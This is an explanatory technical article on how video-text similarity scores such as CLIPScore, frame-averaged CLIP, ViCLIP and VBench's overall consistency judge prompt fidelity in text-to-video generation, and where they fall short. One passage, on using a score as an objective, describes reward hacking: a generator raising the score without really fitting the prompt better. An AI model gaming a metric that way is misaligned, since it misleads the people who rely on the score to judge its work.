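# Video-text similarity scores as judges and objectives for text-to-video generation

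## Why text-to-video models are scored by similarity

A text-to-video model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short video clip. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers refine these models after their main training, describes the task as sampling a video v from a probability distribution p(v | prompt). Most current models do this by diffusion, in which a trained network starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a clip remains (Melnik, Ljubljanac and colleagues, *Video Diffusion Models*, 2024). The starting noise differs from run to run, so one prompt gives many different clips, and there is no single correct video to compare them with.

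Prompt fidelity is how fully and correctly a video shows what its prompt asks for, as people judge it. It is separate from visual quality, and two models can rank differently on each. In *Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six doctoral students rated clips that OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google DeepMind's Veo 3 made from the same 300 prompts. On a scale of 1 to 5, Sora 2 scored higher on the match between video and prompt (4.73 against 4.45), while Veo 3 scored higher on visual quality (4.49 against 4.32).

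### What it costs to ask people

Human ratings define prompt fidelity, but collecting them takes a lot of work. In *Measuring the Quality of Text-to-Video Model Outputs* (2023), Chivileva, Lynch and colleagues made 1,005 clips with five early models and asked 24 people to rate each clip for its match with the prompt and for visual quality. That came to 48,240 ratings, and each volunteer had ten days to finish.

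Raters find it easier to compare two videos side by side than to score each one, but the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Five models make 10 pairings and ten make 45, and raters have to go through a list of prompts for each pairing. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) roughly halved the work with a protocol that uses automatic scores to decide which clips people should look at first and skips comparisons unlikely to change the ranking. They also surveyed 89 papers on video generation and found that 44 used only automatic measures.

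Halving the cost helps with a final ranking of finished models, but it does little for a developer who wants to compare every saved version of a model during training or sort through millions of training clips. According to Li and colleagues, the usual compromise is to screen with automatic scores and have people make the final comparison.

### A measure with no prompt in it

The best-known automatic measure for generated video is the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, from Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*. It needs a set of real videos and a set of generated ones. Every video goes through I3D, a network whose original job was to recognise human actions in YouTube clips, and the activations of its last layer serve as a description of the video. FVD then treats each set of descriptions as a bell-shaped cloud, with a mean μ and a covariance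 matrix Σ, and measures how far apart the real cloud (R) and the generated cloud (G) lie:

FVD = |μ_R − μ_G|² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

A lower score is better. The first term compares the average video of each set, and the trace term compares how the videos spread around that average.

FVD's formula doesn't include the prompt. If a good clip of a dog on a beach and a good clip of a man chopping onions were swapped, so that each sat under the other's prompt, neither would match its prompt, but FVD would stay the same because the set of generated videos is the same. FVD also can't score a single clip, and its value depends on how many videos are used. Unterthiner and colleagues drew two separate samples from one collection of real videos and still got a distance above zero. FVD is also biased as a measure of realism, because it mostly reflects the quality of single frames. *On the Content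 Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) found that heavy damage to the motion in a video raised FVD only slightly.

Researchers filled the gap with scores that compare the video with the text. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), a survey, lists both these scores and measures such as FVD among the standard metrics. The two kinds of measure can disagree. When *CausalAlign* (2026) adapted Wan2.2, an openly available video model, to produce more consistent camera motion, FVD improved but the CLIP score, the most common text-video similarity score, got worse. Prompt fidelity may not have fallen, however, because the semantic score of VBench, a suite of automatic tests, rose in the same experiment.

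### How CLIP puts pictures and sentences in one space

Most of these scores use CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built it from two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Before training, the embedding of a dog photograph is unrelated to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog".

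Training makes them match. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pictures from the internet together with their accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every picture with every text, which gives a table of N × N numbers. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. The training loss treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question (which of these N texts belongs to this picture?) and each column as the reverse question. For picture i the loss is

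−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity of picture i and text j, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the true pair stands out from its row. Adjusting both encoders to shrink it, for rows and columns alike, pushes the similarity of true pairs up and that of mismatches down. This is contrastive training. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries.

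The result is a shared embedding space, in which the embeddings of a picture and a sentence that describes it tend to, but don't always, point in the same direction. The researchers first tried to have the network predict each caption word for word, found this slow, and moved to the easier task of picking out the right text as a whole. A network can presumably often do this from the main objects in the picture, in which case getting the remaining details right would help it little.

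### From a cosine to a CLIPScore

The similarity in that table is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a text embedding t and an image embedding v,

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

where t · v multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |t| is the length of t. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to see how it works. Let t = (4, 3), with length √(16 + 9) = 5. A picture with embedding (3, 4), also of length 5, gives 4·3 + 3·4 = 24, and 24 / 25 = 0.96. A picture with embedding (4, −3) gives 16 − 9 = 7, and 7 / 25 = 0.28. Doubling every entry of an embedding changes nothing, because the cosine depends on direction alone. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

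Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a measure for judging image captions, meaning descriptions that people or programs write for existing pictures:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(t, v), 0)

Negative cosines count as zero, though none were observed. The observed cosines ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so the score multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them over roughly 0 to 1. For example, a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75.

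A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because it is a raw cosine of 0.30 multiplied by 2.5, and 0.30 is an ordinary value for CLIP. *Motion-Adaptive Temporal Attention for Lightweight Video Generation with Stable Diffusion* (2026) reports raw cosines, averaged over the frames of each clip, for several small video generators. AnimateDiff, which has components for motion, scored 0.308. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that generated every frame independently, still scored 0.267, even though its frames barely held together as a video. Rescaling turns these scores into 0.77 and 0.67, which widens the gap but doesn't change the ranking. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. *RoboWorM* (2026), a benchmark for robot videos, found a substantial caption-dependent bias, so a 0.75 for one prompt and a 0.70 for another may be weak evidence of which video is more faithful.

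### What it means to agree with people

Since the absolute values mean so little, researchers check these scores by rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Suppose people rank four clips A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a score ranks them A, C, B, D. Kendall's tau compares the orderings pair by pair. Five of the six possible pairs are in the same order and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the squared differences between each clip's two ranks, here 0, 1, 1 and 0, and gives 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.80. A rho of 0.5 usually means weaker agreement than a tau of 0.5.

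Such figures also depend on whether clips or models were ranked. Video-level agreement compares the score with human ratings clip by clip. System-level agreement averages the score and the ratings over each model's clips, then compares the two resulting rankings of models. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a score can rank models correctly and still be unreliable for individual clips. But a system-level figure has only one data point per model, and there are often only a handful of models.

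### The 2021 validation

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore against several collections of judgments about captions. The table gives the main results. "Accuracy" is the share of caption pairs in which the right caption got the higher score.

| Collection | What the score had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 17,000 expert grades from 1 to 4 | tau 0.512 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 145,000 yes-or-no judgments by crowd workers | tau 0.344 |
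| Composite | 12,000 judgments on photos from three datasets | tau 0.538 |
| Pascal-50S | majority preference in 4,000 caption pairs | 80.7% accuracy |
| FOIL | true caption against a copy with one wrong noun phrase | 87.2% accuracy |
| MSCOCO 2015 challenge | two human-based rankings of 12 captioning systems | rho 0.59 and 0.63 |

Earlier measures compared a caption with reference captions that people had written for the same picture. CLIPScore used no references, yet it beat these measures on all three collections for which a tau was reported. The researchers worried that CLIP might have memorised pictures from the web, so they gathered 250 personal photographs never posted online. On these, CLIPScore picked the caption that most raters preferred in 86% of cases, while the raters agreed among themselves 93% of the time.

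On Pascal-50S, CLIPScore picked the right caption 99.3% of the time when one of two human-written captions belonged to a different picture. But when both captions were correct, it picked the one people preferred only 56.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. On news photographs, where a good caption supplies names and context not visible in the picture, CLIPScore's accuracy was 65%, compared with 93% for METEOR, an old word-matching measure.

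None of this validates CLIPScore for generated video, which needs its own comparison with human ratings. The captioning tests checked whether text matched a given picture, whereas text-to-video scoring checks whether a generated video matches a given prompt, and that video can be wrong in ways that no real photograph is, such as a hand with seven fingers or a dog that dissolves into the sand. Because the tests used still photographs, they also could not show whether the score responds to actions or to the order of events. The system-level result rests on only 12 systems, and the researchers themselves had misgivings about it. Raters now give Sora 2 an average of 4.73 out of 5 for following the prompt, so the comparisons that matter today are mostly between two videos that both get the gist right, which looks much more like the 56.5% case than the 99.3% one.

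Another difference is that every collection in the table is older than CLIP, so nobody could have written or tuned those captions to score well with it.

### One number as judge and objective

A score is a judge when people use it to evaluate finished videos. *SLVMEval* (2026), for example, runs CLIPScore alongside other automatic evaluators on long videos. A score is an objective when a procedure tries to raise or lower it by keeping the best of several clips, filtering training data, training the generator, or searching for prompts on which the generator fails. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues suggested CLIPScore as a possible objective, to be used as a reward for training captioning models.

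Similarity scores suit both jobs, judge and objective, for the same reasons. They need no reference video, so they work for scenes that nobody has filmed. They also work with any prompt, within limits. CLIP's text encoder takes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and *RoboWorM* had to strip a description of the screen layout from its prompts partly for that reason. Scoring also takes little compute. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 picture-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, scoring eight frames from each of the 1,005 videos of Chivileva and colleagues would take about two minutes.

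The remaining property, that the score's gradient can be computed, matters only when the score is used as an objective. Radford and colleagues published CLIP's code and weights, so anyone can compute this gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. In the example above, the text was (4, 3) and the weaker picture was (4, −3), with a cosine of 0.28. The gradient there points in the direction (3, 4). A step of length 1 in that direction moves the picture's embedding to (4.6, −2.2) and raises the cosine to 0.46. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, carries the gradient back through the image encoder to the pixels, and then to the generator's weights if those are open too. A closed model that returns only a score can still be used to choose among finished clips, but it doesn't provide a gradient.

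No human judgment enters that calculation. Some changes to the pixels raise the cosine by making the picture fit the prompt better, but others raise it without improving the fit, which is reward hacking. Li and colleagues list exploitable rewards among the main weaknesses of training by reward, and note that researchers widely reuse training reward models as evaluators. A generator trained against a score will tend to do well on it whether or not its videos have improved, so the score is no longer an independent measure of that generator.

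## Scoring a video frame by frame with an image model

CLIP takes one picture at a time, so the simplest way to score a video with it is to score each frame as a separate picture and take the average. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GODIVA*, set out this frame-averaged score, which often goes by the name CLIPSIM, together with an early text-to-video model that made clips of ten frames. For a prompt t and a video v with L frames,

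SIM(t, v) = (1/L) × [CLIP(t, v₁) + CLIP(t, v₂) + … + CLIP(t, v_L)]

where v₁ is the first frame and CLIP(t, v₁) is its similarity to the prompt. Wu and colleagues expected any matching model to carry over the biases of its training data. They chose CLIP because it already worked on such varied material that they thought the bias would be smaller.

To depend even less on CLIP, they also divided the score by the score of a real video for the same text, and called the result relative matching:

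RM = SIM(t, generated video) / SIM(t, real video)

This needs real footage for every prompt. Wu and colleagues had it because they tested on MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 real clips with 20 human-written captions each. The real clips averaged 0.2423, GODIVA's clips averaged 0.2282, and relative matching came out at 93.48%. (Dividing the two averages gives 94.2%, so the published figure is presumably an average of the ratios for single clips.)

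Even bad videos get most of the raw similarity score that real ones do, so the ratios are all high and close together. GODIVA's 93% therefore doesn't mean its videos were 93% as faithful as real ones. A version of the model with half as many layers still reached 86.94%, but in side-by-side comparisons human raters gave it 9.38 out of 100 for matching the text, against 78.13 for the full model.

The highest figure in the paper, 98.34%, came from generating 32 videos for each prompt and keeping the one that CLIP ranked best. The score was therefore used both to select videos and to evaluate them in the paper that introduced it. The human rating rose too, but only from 78.13 to 81.25.

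### Choices behind the number

The formula doesn't specify which CLIP model to use. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, which takes a 224 by 224 pixel image, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs 512 numbers. *EvalCrafter* (Liu, Cun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 700 prompts, used the same model for video. Fitting a 4K frame to that input size discards more than 99% of its pixels, and small objects mentioned in the prompt may be lost. The wording around the prompt also affects the score. Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" before every caption because it slightly improved agreement with human judgments, and anyone scoring video has to decide whether to keep a phrase about photos.

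Papers also scale the score differently. *GODIVA* multiplies it by 100, so the 0.2423 for real clips appears there as 24.23. With CLIPScore's factor of 2.5, it would be 0.61.

The choice of frames can change the result. Liu and colleagues average over all frames, which in their benchmark meant about 8 for Hotshot-XL (one-second clips at 8 frames a second) and about 96 for Gen2 (four-second clips at 24 frames a second). One could instead sample eight evenly spaced frames, or take a single frame two seconds in.

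These methods disagree when the important moment is short. In a four-second, 96-frame clip of a glass falling and shattering, for example, the six frames that show it breaking might score 0.32 and the other 90 score 0.26.

| Frames used | Score if a sampled frame shows the break | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| All 96 | 0.264 | – |
| Eight, half a second apart | 0.268 | 0.260 |
| One, at two seconds | 0.320 | 0.260 |

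If the break comes at a random time, all three methods give 0.264 on average, but the single-frame score is by far the noisiest. In practice, the break doesn't come at a random time. Two seconds is halfway through a four-second clip but only a fifth of the way through a ten-second one, so a frame taken at a fixed time tends to miss events that the prompt places at the end.

CLIP scores frames quickly, so saving compute is a weak reason to sample only a few frames when judging finished videos. Sampling saves more compute during training, when developers calculate the score repeatedly.

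### What the average leaves out

If a clip's four frames have similarities to the prompt of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.26, its score is their mean, 0.29. The clip gets the same score played backwards, or with its frames in any of their 24 possible orders, because a mean doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This holds for any number of frames and any image encoder, however good.

Suppose a clip of a door opening scores 0.29 for the prompt "a door opens". Played backwards, it shows a door closing but still scores 0.29. The prompt "a door closes" may score slightly differently, say 0.28, because its text embedding is different, but that score is also the same for both versions. Choosing the higher-scoring prompt for each version would therefore give "a door opens" both times and be right once, which is no better than chance. If the score samples frames, reversing the clip can change which frames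 it samples, but that has nothing to do with the direction of the door. Wu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a CLIP for video might judge more accurately, and an encoder that reads several frames together can, at least in principle, tell the two versions apart.

The average also favors clips without motion. In the example, repeating the best frame four times gives a score of 0.31, which is higher than the score of the moving clip it came from. The same is true of any clip whose frames differ in score, because its highest frame score is above its average. This becomes a problem once developers train a generator to raise the score.

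Benchmarks can partly compensate with other measures. EvalCrafter separately scores the amount of motion, based on how far image content shifts between frames. Liu and colleagues added this score because some models tend to produce still videos, which are hard to detect with measures of consistency between frames.

### Why the scores sit so close together

The example used differences of a few hundredths because real scores also differ by about that much. One reason is CLIP's training loss, which compares the true text with the other texts in the batch. If every similarity in a row rose by the same amount c, the numerator and denominator of the fraction would both grow by a factor of exp(c/τ), and the factor would cancel. The loss therefore depends on the differences between similarities in a row and doesn't directly set their overall level.

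The differences in cosine similarity don't need to be large either. Trained CLIP has a temperature τ of 1/100, so a lead of 0.02 makes the true text exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as a rival. With a lead of 0.15 over each of the other 32,767 texts in a batch, the true text has a probability of 99%, and further training does little to widen the lead.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described another reason in *Mind the Gap*. They put 5,000 pictures and their captions through CLIP and found that the image embeddings all lay in one region of the space and the text embeddings in a completely separate one. They called this the modality gap. Every embedding had length 1, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart.

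A gap of that size limits how high the average score can be. For two embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. The average squared distance between a picture and its caption can't be smaller than the squared distance between the two centres, which is 0.82² = 0.67. The average cosine of true pairs therefore can't exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66, even if CLIP matched every picture with its caption perfectly. The cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed stopped at about 0.4, so the gap accounts for only part of the missing range.

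Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random weights a network has before training. Such a network maps its outputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, for example, pairs of pictures had an average cosine of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights start with different cones, and contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that the gap appears even when training starts without one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) still found a gap in a simulated ideal case that excluded the causes proposed until then, and attributed it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched training pairs, the temperature and too little training. According to *On the modality gap and the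 contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

For scoring, it matters more whether one can remove the gap. The obvious way is to shift the image and text embeddings towards each other until their centres meet, but a higher cosine obtained this way would not be a better score. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that the distance between the centres explains most of the gap but not all of it, and that all but one earlier attempt to remove it had made CLIP worse at tasks that involve both images and text.

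### Different videos, nearly the same score

*EIDT-V* (Jagpal, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025) shows how little the scores can vary. The paper presents a method, also called EIDT-V, that makes videos with an image model and no extra training, and compares it with three others of the same kind on 50 prompts. Across all the methods and image models tested, the average CLIP score ranged from 0.271 to 0.294, with standard deviations of 0.022 to 0.034, although the videos looked clearly different. For the four methods on the same image model, eight people also ranked the videos by how well they matched the description.

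| Method | CLIP score (mean ± standard deviation) | Mean human rank for match (1 is best, 4 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| T2V-Zero | 0.294 ± 0.026 | 2.7 |
| EIDT-V | 0.278 ± 0.030 | 2.1 |
| DirecT2V | 0.276 ± 0.025 | 3.1 |
| Free-Bloom | 0.271 ± 0.022 | 2.0 |

Free-Bloom had the lowest CLIP score and the best human rank. T2V-Zero had the highest CLIP score and came third with people.

The gap of 0.023 between T2V-Zero and Free-Bloom is probably real, even though it is only about one standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how much single clips vary, and averages over 50 prompts vary much less. If each average covers one clip per prompt, the uncertainty in the difference is only about 0.005. The gap of 0.007 between EIDT-V and Free-Bloom could easily be chance. CLIP seems to respond to something in T2V-Zero's videos that the raters weren't looking for.

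Free-Bloom, DirecT2V and EIDT-V all use a language model to write a separate prompt for each frame, so that the scene can change over time, but the score compares every frame with the original prompt. T2V-Zero doesn't write separate prompts. In the examples that Jagpal and colleagues show, its chameleon doesn't change colour and its astronaut doesn't appear to wave. These failures may barely lower its CLIP score, because each frame still shows a chameleon or an astronaut. Many of Jagpal and colleagues' prompts describe a change, such as a traffic light going from red to green. The single frame that best matches that prompt might well have both lights on at once, which no correct video would show.

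The study had too few raters (eight) and methods (four) to show how often CLIP and people disagree in general, and the raters also differed a good deal among themselves. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a lead of 0.02 means better prompt fidelity.

### Scores from different papers

Comparing published scores across papers leads to implausible conclusions. The real clips in *GODIVA* averaged 0.242, which is lower than every method in *EIDT-V*. This would mean that camera footage matches its own captions less well than a series of frames from an image model.

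Newer papers don't solve this. *AtlasVid* (Mai, Zhang and Tai, 2026), which presents a method for long videos in very high resolution, reports CLIP scores of 0.285 to 0.308 for five generators. The highest, 0.3076, belongs to a small version of Wan2.1 and nearly equals the 0.308 that *Motion-Adaptive Temporal Attention* reported for the much older AnimateDiff. The two scores come from different prompts, and possibly from different encoders and frames, so they can't show whether the newer model follows prompts better.

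Encoders differ in the scale of their scores as well as in quality. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared CLIP models of various sizes and found that the modality gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew. It measured the gap rather than video scores, so this is indirect evidence that a larger model would give the same video a different cosine.

Relative matching, the generated video's score divided by the real video's, corrects for only some differences between encoders. Suppose a generated video scores 0.25 and the real one scores 0.30, so relative matching is 83%. An encoder that doubled both cosines would leave the ratio unchanged, but one that added 0.10 to both would give 0.35 / 0.40, or 88%, for the same two videos. Relative matching also can't be computed for a prompt that nobody has filmed, because it needs a real video's score.

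Frame-averaged scores are comparable only when the prompts, encoder, frames and rescaling are all the same, which usually means within a single table. *EIDT-V* doesn't report which CLIP version produced its scores or which frames were sampled, so a researcher couldn't add a fifth method to the comparison from the paper alone.

### Adapting the score to long videos

Long videos strain the method further. *SLVMEval*, which tests automatic evaluators on real videos and deliberately damaged copies, has videos that last 19 minutes on average and nearly three hours at most. It uses FFmpeg, a standard video-processing program, to find the cuts and split each video into clips. It then takes the middle frame of every clip, computes the CLIPScore between that frame and the prompt, and averages over the clips:

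score = (1/N) × [CLIPScore(m₁, p) + … + CLIPScore(m_N, p)]

Here N is the number of clips, m₁ is the middle frame of the first clip, and p is the whole prompt. Every clip counts equally, regardless of its length.

The prompts are long too, because each one joins the captions of all the clips in the video. To get past CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, *SLVMEval* uses Jina CLIP v2, which accepts up to 8,192. Even that is probably too short for many prompts. The average prompt has about 58,000 characters, or more than 14,000 tokens by the common rule of thumb of four characters per token in English. Most of the text that does fit describes other parts of the video, so even a frame that matches its own caption exactly matches only a small part of the text.

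This score has the same weaknesses as the four-frame example. Cutting a required scene from the video raises the average whenever that scene scored below the rest. To test for missing motion, *SLVMEval* freezes some clips on their middle frame, which is roughly the frame the score already uses. To test for the order of events, it moves clips to other places in the video, which leaves most of the middle frames unchanged. CLIPScore did about as well as guessing on both tests.

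## Scoring a whole clip with a model trained on video

Frame averaging ignores the order of events. A video-text model instead encodes several frames together as a single clip embedding, which can be compared with the prompt's embedding. The main example is ViCLIP, which *InternVid* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced along with the video dataset it was trained on.

### From eight frames to one embedding

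ViCLIP starts as a copy of CLIP, with both encoders already trained on pictures and text. Wang and colleagues then changed the image encoder's attention, the operation in every layer that updates the description of each patch of a picture using the other patches. In ViCLIP, the update also uses patches from the other frames, so the encoder can relate the edge of a door in the first frame to the same edge in the last one. Attention alone ignores the order of its inputs, so video encoders usually also mark each patch with its frame's position in time.

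The result is one embedding for all the frames, and the score is a single cosine:

score = cos( text encoder(prompt), video encoder(frame 1, …, frame 8) )

Reversing the frames can change this score, though whether it changes in the right direction depends on what the encoder has learned.

Wang and colleagues used eight evenly spaced frames when they tested ViCLIP without further training, and 12 when they tested it after fine-tuning on a retrieval benchmark. Eight frames are about half a second apart in a four-second clip, but more than seven seconds apart in a one-minute clip. The shattering glass from the earlier example was visible for only a quarter of a second, so it could easily fall between two frames.

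Training uses the same contrastive loss as CLIP, with video clips in place of pictures. The clips come from InternVid, which Wang and colleagues built by cutting 7.1 million YouTube videos at scene changes into 234 million clips. The clips last 11.7 seconds on average, and 85% last ten seconds or less. Each has a caption written by software, averaging 17.6 words. The researchers trained versions of ViCLIP on subsets of 10 to 200 million clips, and a filtered subset of 10 million gave the best results on most tests without fine-tuning.

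Attention across frames takes more computation than attention within each frame. If each frame has a 16 by 16 grid of patches, eight frames have 2,048 patches. Comparing patches only within their own frame takes about half a million comparisons per layer, while comparing all of them takes 4.2 million. To reduce computation during training, Wang and colleagues hid a random share of the patches. In their smaller runs they hid 90%, which would leave about 205 of the 2,048 patches and about 1% of the comparisons. Towards the end of training they stopped hiding patches, because the model would process complete frames in use. Training on 50 million pairs took three days on 64 Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics cards.

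Models trained on video are usually tested on retrieval, which means finding the right video for a caption in a large collection. On MSR-VTT, without fine-tuning, ViCLIP ranked the right video first for 42.4% of captions, compared with 29.0% for CLIP with averaged frame embeddings. Attention across time can't account for all of this gain, because ViCLIP had also trained on millions of captioned videos. When trained on 10 million randomly chosen InternVid clips, it reached only 36.4%, so almost half of its lead over CLIP came from choosing the clips better.

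### Fine-tuned CLIP and matching heads

*FETV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 619 prompts, tested two other kinds of score that use video training. One, CLIPScore-ft, keeps CLIP as an image model. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 7,000 MSR-VTT videos, following the recipe in *CLIP4Clip* (2021) for adapting CLIP to video retrieval. To score a video, they averaged the embeddings of 16 frames and took the cosine between this average and the prompt's embedding.

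Averaging embeddings is slightly different from averaging scores. If all embeddings have length 1, then

cos(t, average embedding) = average of the frame cosines / length of the average embedding

Suppose two frames each have a cosine of 0.30 with the prompt. If the frames are identical, their average has length 1 and the score is 0.30. If the frames have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, their average has length √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and the score rises to 0.32. This partly offsets the advantage that still videos have under ordinary frame averaging. The order of the frames still has no effect on the score.

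The other score, UMTScore, comes from the matching head of UMT, a video-text model. UMT has a video encoder, a text encoder and a cross-modal decoder that processes the outputs of both encoders together. The decoder is trained to predict whether a text and a video match, and UMTScore is its output for a video and its prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, UMT was trained first on 25 million video-text pairs with four frames per video, and then on MSR-VTT with 12 frames per video.

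ViCLIP compresses a clip into one list of numbers, called an embedding, before comparing it with the prompt. If the embedding doesn't record which hand holds the cup, the comparison can't recover that detail. A decoder can compare the prompt's words with the more detailed output of the video encoder, so in principle it can check the hand when the prompt mentions it. In *FETV*, UMTScore agreed with human ratings better than the other automatic scores, but its training data and network also differed from theirs, so the matching head may not be the only reason.

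However, the decoder has to run again for each pairing of a video with a text. To compare 1,000 videos with 1,000 prompts, a two-encoder model runs an encoder once for each video and each prompt, or 2,000 times, and then computes a million cosines, which takes almost no compute. A model with a matching head needs the same encoder runs plus a million decoder runs. This matters when someone searches a large collection for clips that fit a prompt, but much less when judging a generator, because each video has only one prompt and 1,000 videos therefore need only 1,000 decoder runs.

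| | Frame-averaged CLIP (image-text) | ViCLIP (video-text, two encoders) | UMTScore (video-text, matching head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Any number of frames, scored one by one | Usually 8 frames together | 12 frames together, then matched with the text |
| Training data | 400 million pictures with text | CLIP's data, then 10 to 200 million video clips | 25 million video-text pairs, then MSR-VTT |
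| Can frame order change the score? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clip length | Any, but brief events count for little | Mostly trained on clips of up to 10 seconds; can miss events between frames | Can miss events between frames |
| Cost per video | One image-encoder run per frame | One video-encoder run | One video-encoder run and one decoder run per prompt |
| Can text and video be embedded separately? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the decoder must then process each pair |

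CLIPScore-ft belongs with frame-averaged CLIP in this table and differs only in its training data. The fine-tuning takes comparatively little compute and doesn't change the compute needed to score each frame.

### Two per cent of the VBench total

Most readers of model comparisons will have encountered ViCLIP through VBench, usually without knowing it. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divides the evaluation of video generators into 16 dimensions, with about 100 prompts for each. Seven dimensions measure quality without reference to the prompt, while the other nine measure whether the video matches it. Most of these nine use specialised tools, such as an object detector that checks whether a requested object appears.

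Three of the nine are similarity scores. "Appearance style" uses ordinary CLIP to compare frames with a description such as "watercolor painting". "Temporal style" uses ViCLIP to compare the video with a description of camera movement, for example. "Overall consistency" is the ViCLIP similarity between a video and its whole prompt, calculated on a set of general prompts. Huang and colleagues called it an "aiding metric" and used other dimensions for more specific checks.

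The raw cosines are small, so VBench rescales them. The settings file for its leaderboard on Hugging Face gives a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.364 for overall consistency:

normalised score = (raw score − 0) / (0.364 − 0)

A raw score of 0.273 therefore becomes 0.75. This multiplies the cosine by about 2.75, much as CLIPScore multiplies it by 2.5. VBench then averages the nine prompt-related dimensions into a semantic score and the seven others into a quality score, in which the amount of motion has half the weight of the rest. The total is

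Total = (4 × Quality + Semantic) / 5

Overall consistency makes up one ninth of the semantic score, which makes up one fifth of the total, so its weight in the total is 1/45, or 2.2%. If a model's raw ViCLIP score rose from 0.273 to 0.283, its total would rise by 0.06 points on a scale of 100. Subject consistency, which measures whether a person or object keeps the same appearance throughout the video, has a weight of 12.3%.

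A high VBench total is therefore weak evidence of prompt fidelity. Even together, the nine prompt-related dimensions make up only 20% of it, so developers who care about prompt fidelity should look at the semantic score separately. Because of this small weight, training a generator to raise its ViCLIP score could add only a little to its total.

Overall consistency is quick to compute. Notes in hpcaitech's *calc vbench*, the evaluation script for the open video generator Open-Sora, list its running time as two minutes, compared with 14 for the check on multiple objects.

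### Where similarity scores are still in use

Researchers continued to use the older scores after video-text models became available. Wang and colleagues themselves used frame-averaged CLIP, not ViCLIP, when they tested whether InternVid could improve a text-to-video generator. The score rose from 0.266 to 0.295 when they added InternVid clips to the training data. In 2025, *Bridging Text and Video Generation* still described CLIPSIM as widely used but too limited to assess a video model as a whole, and suggested that VBench could become the standard.

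CLIP-based scores and overall consistency were still in use in 2026. *AtlasVid* and *SLVMEval* included CLIP-based scores. AISBench's *VBench 1.0* (2026), the documentation of a testing toolkit, includes overall consistency and gives the same formula for the total.

Other benchmarks have moved to measuring narrower properties. VBench-2.0, the 2025 successor to VBench, has 18 dimensions, and none is a general similarity between video and prompt. They include the order of motions, changes in an object's attributes, and complex plots. Another way to replace a similarity score is to ask a model questions about the video. Liu and colleagues tried this for *FETV* in 2023, using one language model to turn each prompt into yes-or-no questions and another to answer them from the video.

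### Matching captions without learning motion

Training on video doesn't guarantee that an encoder learns much about motion. Suppose a clip shows a man chopping onions, and the model has to pick its caption from thousands of others in the batch. A single frame with a man, a knife and an onion is usually enough, because few of the other captions mention all three. The model needs the motion only if another caption describes the same objects with a different action.

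Learning from such rare cases does little to reduce the contrastive loss. For example, one clip in a thousand might have a rival caption in its batch that differs only in direction, such as "a door closes" for a clip of a door opening. A model that can't tell the two captions apart gives each a probability of one half, so its loss on that clip is −log(0.5), or 0.69. Learning the direction would remove this loss, but it would lower the average over all clips by only 0.0007. The model can probably reduce the loss more by recognising objects better.

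*Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) describes a model trained on text and one randomly chosen frame per video, with several frames combined only at test time. The model did well on popular video-text benchmarks, even against models designed to use information across time. The researchers concluded that these datasets have a static appearance bias, meaning that the look of the objects and scenes reveals much of the answer. A model can therefore score well on them without having learned anything about the order of events.

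Retrieval results for CLIP4Clip are consistent with this. *X-CLIP* (2022) reports that a version that averaged the frames ranked the right video first for 43.4% of captions, while a version that processed them as a sequence did so for 42.8%. The gap is too small to show that averaging is better, but the sequence model gained nothing from having access to the frame order.

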